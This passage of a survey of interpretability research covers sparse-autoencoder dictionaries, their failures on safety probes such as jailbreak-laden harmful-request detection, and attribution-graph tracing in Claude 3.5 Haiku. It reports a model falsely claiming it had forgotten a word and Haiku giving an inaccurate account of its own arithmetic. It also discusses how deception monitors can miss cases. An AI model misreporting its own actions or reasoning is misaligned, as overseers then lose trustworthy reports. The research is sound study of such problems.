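The experiment shows what the direction does at a strength the model never produces on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the normal range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related entries normally rise together, whereas the Templeton team changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically repeats a single token forever. The experiment confirms that the direction pushes the model toward the bridge, but gives less evidence of how the model uses it when somebody asks for directions to San Francisco.

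### Tests at ordinary strength

Setting an entry to zero tests its effect without using extreme values. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each entry raised the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five entries with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. Ranking entries by activation would have missed most of these, since the Lakers entry was the 70th most active.

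When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the entries for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Delisle and Tan found that ablation can do damage merely by breaking a cancellation. That is less of a worry here because it would not obviously produce this difference between the two questions. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable example. On some other prompts, the important entries mostly described the words in the prompt or the answer, with no visible steps in between.

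The researchers tested the label of another feature with counterexamples. The feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, which suggested the label "typos". But it was inactive on "rihgt" in English directions and active on code that divides by zero, so "errors in code" fits better. When the researchers set the feature's activation to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times the maximum and gave the model faulty code, the model produced the output the code would have had without the fault.

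Anthropic studies these features partly for safety, and the dictionaries include features for deception, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a language model can't delete part of its input. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised that feature's activation to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

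Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the presence of such features. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal, whether or not it ever betrays anyone. They also say that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

### Concepts the dictionary lacks

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the large dictionary. To search for a concept, they put its name in a prompt, took the five most active features, had Claude label them, and asked a person whether any label referred specifically to that concept.

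Whether a concept has an entry depends mainly on how often it appears in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary with N entries in use has an even chance of containing a concept that makes up about one in N words. The large dictionary has about 12 million entries in use, so it should contain about half of the concepts that occur once in every 12 million words. To have an even chance of containing a concept that occurs once in a billion words, a dictionary would need about a billion entries in use. This makes rare and dangerous behaviours hard to find. The dictionary was trained on text that resembled the model's own training text, so it is unclear whether a concept's frequency in one or the other matters.

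The dictionary can lack an entry for a concept and still capture it through a combination of other entries. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. But a person looking for New York City would have to know which entries to combine.

Templeton and colleagues believe they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. Finding the rest with this method, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Claude. They also see problems that a bigger dictionary would not fix. A feature may be spread over several layers, including later ones that the dictionary doesn't cover. And nobody knows the correct list of features, so the loss is only a stand-in for the researchers' goal of a dictionary that people can understand.

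### Features that split

Larger dictionaries add entries for rarer concepts and split existing entries into more specific ones. For example, the small dictionary has one entry for San Francisco, the medium one has two, and the large one has eleven. Other entries cover new ground, such as a group about earthquakes that has no nearby counterpart in the small dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues had seen this feature splitting in their one-layer model. Base64 encoding had one entry in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Another dictionary had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts. They suggest that the model has clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, choosing the wrong size does little harm, but "the San Francisco feature" is partly a product of the size somebody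 chose. A researcher who ablates only one of eleven entries could wrongly conclude that San Francisco doesn't matter.

Splitting can also make a good label wrong for some inputs. The Arabic script entry was inactive on several examples of "al-", the Arabic for "the", because a different entry covered them. Someone using the first entry to detect Arabic would have missed these tokens, and could not have learned this from its top examples.

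### Later repairs

Shrinkage comes from the penalty, so several later designs change how they enforce sparsity. A gated autoencoder computes whether an entry is active separately from how large its activation is, and applies the penalty only to the first. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. With k = 1, the cat example would give 2 instead of 1.8. The researcher also sets the number of active entries directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it.

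Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address splitting. During training, the first few entries have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the general Arabic entry is in the first group and the "al-" entry is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct "al-" without the later entry. This encourages the general entry to stay active on "al-", while the later groups can still hold finer distinctions.

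Neither design helps outsiders check results on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights and size are secret. For results they could check, researchers turned to dictionaries for open models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. By 2026 they were using them to classify text, to look for rare concepts with specially trained entries, and to study the dictionaries themselves, as Gerasimov and colleagues did in their work on stability.

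In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied the effects of dictionary entries, which most labels leave out. They multiplied each entry's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find which words the entry makes more likely. This requires no example texts or second language model. One entry in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

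Liu and Deng counted an entry as semantic if its top words were similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if a few words dominated. On average across layers, about a quarter of the entries in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria. The exact share means little because it depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they changed the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no entries in the early layers promoted a coherent group of words, while over half did in the last layer. The encoder weights showed the reverse, with early entries recognising particular input words.

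Liu and Deng then ablated 100 semantic entries per layer in two of the models, each on the text that activated it most, and compared each with a non-semantic entry of matching size. The semantic entry had the larger effect on its top word in 88 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. So the weights predict what these entries do, at least where they are most active. Many of the remaining entries may have effects that no list of words could describe. For example, an entry can change which earlier words the next layer attends to without making any particular word more likely.

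## Testing dictionary features against simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues left open whether any entries in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were useful for safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with a simpler method on a safety task, in the report "Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks". Their team had earlier published Gemma Scope, a free collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models.

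The team reasoned that if dictionaries are a big step towards understanding models, they should already help with some task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability.

### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect whether a chatbot's user wanted something harmful. This is harder when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text added to get a model to answer when it would normally refuse. The correct label depended only on what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

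The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words. A second test set used different sources and different tricks:

| | Training set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), requests that only seem toxic, and internal chat data |
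| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play prompts | Two others |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words, or ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The baseline was a linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary probes worked the same way but could use only 1 to 50 dictionary entries.

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do well on familiar requests and the dictionary probes to do better on the shifted set. They thought harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, so a probe limited to a few entries would have little room to learn accidental differences between the datasets.

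The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on both the training data and new requests of the same kind, and over 0.999 on the shifted set. A single dictionary entry generally did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. A dictionary probe with about 20 entries fitted the training data and worked on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

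The original dictionaries' training data did not include the model's own chat replies. Training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe on the real activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on the shifted set. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent, and testing only on familiar requests would have revealed almost none of that loss.

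The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries, because the team had used them to clean the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated the two sources seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which presumably made the linear probe more reliable too.

Smith and colleagues could not determine why the dictionaries did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly. The dictionary may also have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. Or it may have represented the accidental differences just as clearly as the real signal.

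The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. This result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also found few tasks where dictionaries beat good baselines. The team still considered dictionaries useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding faults in datasets.

### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

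Detecting harmful intent might just be a bad task for dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The two projects were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

With so many dictionaries available, one of them could do best on a task by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by taking the one that did best on validation data, and then measured it once on the test data. They compared choosing from five standard methods with choosing from those five plus dictionary probes. With dictionary probes available, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

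They then tried conditions that should favour a probe with readable inputs: as few as two training examples, positive examples as rare as 5%, or wrong labels on up to half of the training examples. Dictionaries did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with shifted test data, dictionaries often did worse than logistic regression.

The results also depended on how good the baseline was. Dictionary probes that read only the last token of each text won on 2.2% of the datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the baseline still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could read the whole text too. In 2024 Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the difference could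 be because the earlier study used only one dataset or because its baseline combined tokens in a weaker way.

A label that fits an entry well in English can fail in another language. An entry labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the entry was most active in English and inactive in French. The Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet had passed a similar test, so each entry needs its own check. A label can also omit something an entry detects well. One entry detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

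### Steering with a dictionary entry

A poor detector might still be good for steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope entries, so the dictionary should have had an entry for every concept. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that expressed each concept. The methods that need labelled examples had 144 per concept.

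One of the simplest methods is difference in means:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

To measure steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. For ratings a, b and c, the overall score was their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

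Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero in any category makes the whole score zero. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asked would therefore score badly. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
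| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than using any dictionary entry. But the last two rows suggest that the labels caused much of the failure at detection. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose the entry that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector, but under another label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

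Even 0.917 is not impressive, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. This is also a weakness of the benchmark, because if word counts are enough to recognise the concepts, the detection test can't show much about whether a method detects anything deeper.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe is an even clearer example, because it was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the dictionary. A label can accurately describe what activates an entry without describing the entry's effect, as with OpenAI's full-stop neuron.

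Later work suggests that a better choice of entries can fix some of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to choose and label the entries, and steered almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results. When they used only the parts of the procedure based on interpretability, the chosen entries still had a surprisingly strong causal connection to their labels. So the dictionary's low score on the original benchmark was partly due to the labels and the way entries were chosen. But the supervised procedure needs labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of a dictionary is that it can learn directions without them.

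### Why an entry can miss the word "short"

Some errors come from the training objective. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied entries that seem to represent a word's first letter. Such an entry can miss words that a more specific entry covers, which they call feature absorption. The Arabic script entry missed "al-" in much the same way.

Suppose a layer uses the direction (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short". The activation vector for "sand" is (1, 0). For "short", which has both features, it is (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has one entry for each direction. But there is another dictionary that also reconstructs both words perfectly, in which the direction of the "short" entry is (1, 1). In the L1 penalty, an activation of 1 costs the length of the entry's direction, which is about 1.41 for (1, 1):

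| Word | Obvious dictionary: "S" entry, "short" entry | Penalty | Absorbing dictionary: "S" entry, "short" entry | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| short | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty and no extra error, so training pushes toward it. The encoder can turn off the "S" entry for "short" just by using the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a setup like this, where one feature appears only when another is present.

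The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One entry detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a second entry that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. The second entry's direction matched the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as well as the first entry's did. But it was about five times as active as the first entry usually is, so it contributed about the same amount of "starts with S".

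When the researchers ablated the "short" entry, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the entry's direction that matched the probe. So the model represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but a person watching the "S" entry would not have seen this.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. Their results suggest that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary isn't enough to prevent it. This is a serious problem for safety monitoring, because an entry for deception could look accurate on its top examples but miss the kinds of deception that have entries of their own. Matryoshka dictionaries try to fix absorption directly, and Smith and colleagues describe them as a small change that seems to have made substantial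 progress on it.

### Whether the entries are basic units

If entries were a model's basic units, two training runs of the dictionary should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of entries appeared in both runs for Llama 3 8B, but this figure depends on what counts as the same entry. They paired the two dictionaries' entries one to one to maximize the overall similarity of the paired directions, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. An entry counted as shared only if it was paired with the same entry both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

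By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42% of their entries. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched entries had labels that predicted their activations well, so one training run probably misses many features that a person could understand.

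The fraction of entries that dictionaries shared fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. The older design with an L1 penalty was more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of entries were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries of the older type. Switching to TopK to avoid shrinkage may therefore make the entries less reproducible.

According to Gerasimov and colleagues, most unstable entries respond to rare patterns in the surface form of the text. This makes the instability less worrying for common concepts. But measuring reconstruction quality can't replace checking for instability, because functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states.

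Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a dictionary's entries are complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they used stitching, which combines entries from dictionaries of different sizes, and concluded that the dictionaries were incomplete. To test indivisibility, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector.

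Entries from a large dictionary often turned out to be combinations of entries from a smaller one. For example, a hypothetical entry for "violin" might split into "musical instrument" and "strings". Such an entry can still be useful, just as "violin" is a useful word. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task or looking for basic units in another way. A later paper, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), also reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in dictionary features.

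### Readable entries from a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues evaluated dictionaries with the random-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights.

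For each dictionary, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen entries. The researchers then tested each label by marking words in passages and asking the language model which passages had the right words marked for the entry. In many cases, especially in larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the labels scored close to chance.

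The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, so a dictionary can contain an entry that responds only to "Tuesday". The label "Tuesday" would be accurate even though the network had learned nothing about days of the week. A high label score is therefore evidence that the label describes the entry, but it doesn't show that training created the feature.

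Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activate each entry. In the later layers of trained models, the entries responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract features, while in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few. The researchers claim only that average label scores can miss anything more that dictionaries learn from trained models, not that there is nothing more to learn. These scores did differ between trained and random networks in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, but the difference shrinks in larger models.

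A dictionary can also have an excellent average label score even if the few entries that matter most are unreadable. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most entries each recognise one pair of words, while a few entries reconstruct everything else. They recommend weighting each entry's score by how often it is active.

### Discovery without labelled examples

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to testing dictionaries with probes limited to a few entries. He argued that even a dictionary that perfectly split activations into readable concepts might not help such a probe handle unfamiliar data. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the labels and remove the irrelevant entries. Members of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap between linear probes and dictionaries still matters. They argued that if a linear probe can find a useful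 direction for harmful intent and a dictionary can't, the dictionary has not isolated a concept that people need.

Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a test similar to Marks's, with a language model in place of the person. OpenAI's o1 ranked the eight entries in a probe by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the top entry raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. These gains were much smaller than the drop the shift had caused, because even a relevant entry such as "mentions of living rooms" could fail on French text.

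Marks also argues that dictionaries could help when nobody has the right labelled examples. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but has also learned to use their gender. Training a probe for gender alone requires examples that separate gender from profession. With a dictionary, a person can instead find the entries about gender and remove them. The method worked, but researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that few other methods could work on a harder version. One commenter in the discussion doubts that such cases will be common, because people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could use that effort to collect the missing examples.

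The case for dictionaries is stronger when the goal is discovery, because a probe needs a concept to start from. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary entry that seemed to respond to bad grammar in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences on which the entry disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Logistic regression also exposed such errors, so finding them did not require a dictionary. But the single entry was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because one entry has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels.

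In another dataset, the researchers used a dictionary feature for punctuation to find that text written by ChatGPT was more likely to end in a full stop than text written by people. They later found the same difference with a logistic regression probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. A dictionary still has a practical advantage because it can point to many separate patterns at once, often with existing labels, while a single probe gives only one direction to investigate.

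Another participant in the discussion compares dictionaries to clustering algorithms, which group similar data without anyone specifying the groups. Such methods can suggest hypotheses about a model without finding the true directions it uses. It is still unclear whether dictionaries suggest better hypotheses than simpler methods, including those that need no access to a model's activations. Marks agrees with most of this and thinks approximate interpretability can be valuable. But he accepts that many people had hoped to ensure a model's safety through an exhaustive and accurate account of it, and that they probably need to revise their expectations.

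## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines features into an answer

Explaining how a model reaches an answer requires knowing how its features connect, as well as what each one represents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that features for Kobe Bryant, California and capitals all helped the model name Sacramento as the capital of the state where Bryant played. The Bryant feature might have activated the California feature, which then led to the answer, or each feature might have affected the answer separately. Even accurate labels for every feature in the dictionary would not show which of these happened.

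In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing such connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

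In a typical transformer layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the computation that follows. The effect of one feature on a later one passes through the neurons in between and depends on what else those neurons receive. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time.

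Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the neurons in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) is a table of weights that turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

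The cross-layer design makes the traced paths shorter. When Ameisen and colleagues gave each layer its own transcoder and asked which country goes with Copenhagen, they found a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined them all in layer 1. But the separate transcoders had also revealed Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another. The shorter version hides this, which is misleading if the original model works that way too.

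The researchers build a **replacement model** by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the outputs of the real neurons. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so they make a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between each real output and its prediction as an **error term**. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each earlier token, and its factors for rescaling activations. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee it however bad the transcoder is.

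With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. The **attribution graph** has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. The connection from source s to target t has the strength

A(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the paths from s to t that don't go through another feature. The connections into a feature add up to its value before the activation function, which sets the value to zero if it is below a threshold.

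For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets input from a Texas feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), a feature for naming capitals (activation 3, weight 0.4) and an error term that contributes −0.2. Its total input is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. If the threshold is 2, the feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 1 and the feature would be inactive.

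These numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues found this kind of path in Haiku's graph, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

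### 36 + 59

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating another for sums near 92. A separate path computes the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating another for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

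The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such a step. Before its activation function, a feature that receives the two numbers separately can only add a quantity g that depends on the first number to a quantity h that depends on the second. For any g and h,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both bracketed sums on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore can't compute a feature for "the sum is 5" in one step.

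The researchers could check the labels on this path unusually well by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Labels based only on examples of text had often been wrong. For instance, the researchers had thought the "6 + 9" feature detected sums ending in 5. Most features in other graphs have only these less reliable labels, because nobody can list every relevant input.

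To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features and measured the effect on the rest. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the exact digits probably don't mean much.

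Text with no plus sign provided a better test. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as the label implies.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Its description was roughly right about 6 + 9 but not about how it found the tens digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to do arithmetic by a different process. So asking a model how it reached an answer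 is a poor way to check a graph.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write most of the line without planning a rhyme and then choose a suitable word at the end.

In the graph for "rabbit", however, important features were active on the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they promoted features for comparisons. The model had apparently selected the line's last word in advance and was writing the rest of the line to fit it.

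When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They had not added anything about habits, so this is good evidence that the model already had "habit" available as a second candidate. They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, at one position at a time. The final word was affected only when they intervened at the line break.

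When the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. The true rate may be slightly lower, since one of the successes they print ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

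### What the interventions tested

Some of these experiments were almost certain to succeed, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. If the graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, suppressing A while the attention patterns stay frozen will almost certainly reduce B. Effects further along, on the model's output or on a feature that depends on B, are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the output, such as "Sacramento" and "habit".

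The researchers could also choose how to intervene, and they usually picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they reversed them. When they injected a feature, they often made it much more active than normal, so the results have the same weakness as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, so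 a graph predicts effects more reliably over one or two steps than over a long chain.

### How much the graphs leave out

The best replacement model for the 18-layer network, run without error terms or frozen attention, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest cases. The result may not carry over to Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer network's.

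Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

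Many of the failures occur because the method freezes the attention patterns. In one example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model selected that option through its attention patterns, and the method does not explain how those patterns were formed.

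Error terms can hide the important step too. When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. This can hide why Haiku answers a question, because it declines unless familiar names suppress the features for declining.

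Much of the grouping by hand is needed because of feature splitting, which also affects sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. A mechanism found on one prompt may therefore involve different features on another.

Later work has made modest progress. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scores graphs by the share of influence on the output that comes through features rather than error terms, counting only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. On 100 prompts, its new transcoder, which shares a budget of active features across the layers, had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for one that applies the budget layer by layer. By this strict measure, more than a third of the influence is still unexplained. *Automated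 Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to a model that also reads images, still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

These gaps limit what an auditor could conclude. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem.

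### Rhymes in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public. They can build similar graphs for open models with software that Anthropic released in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other researchers have used simpler methods to look for planned rhymes.

The results differ between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". The feature also tends to be active on the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same words but not on the line break.

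Model size may explain some of the differences. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for signs of planning in couplets, and compared their accuracy at the line break and at the first token of the next line. In the Gemma 3 family, the line break's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model in each showed a clear advantage. A probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects, but the pattern fits the missing line-break response in Llama 3.1 8B.

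*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits with transcoders and found a different process in larger Qwen3 models. These models begin the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect that the line is about to end cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, and rhyming features then produce the final word. This is much closer to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Haiku. It means that a model can rhyme well without choosing the word in advance, though it doesn't count against their result, since the models are different.

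### Circuits made of neurons

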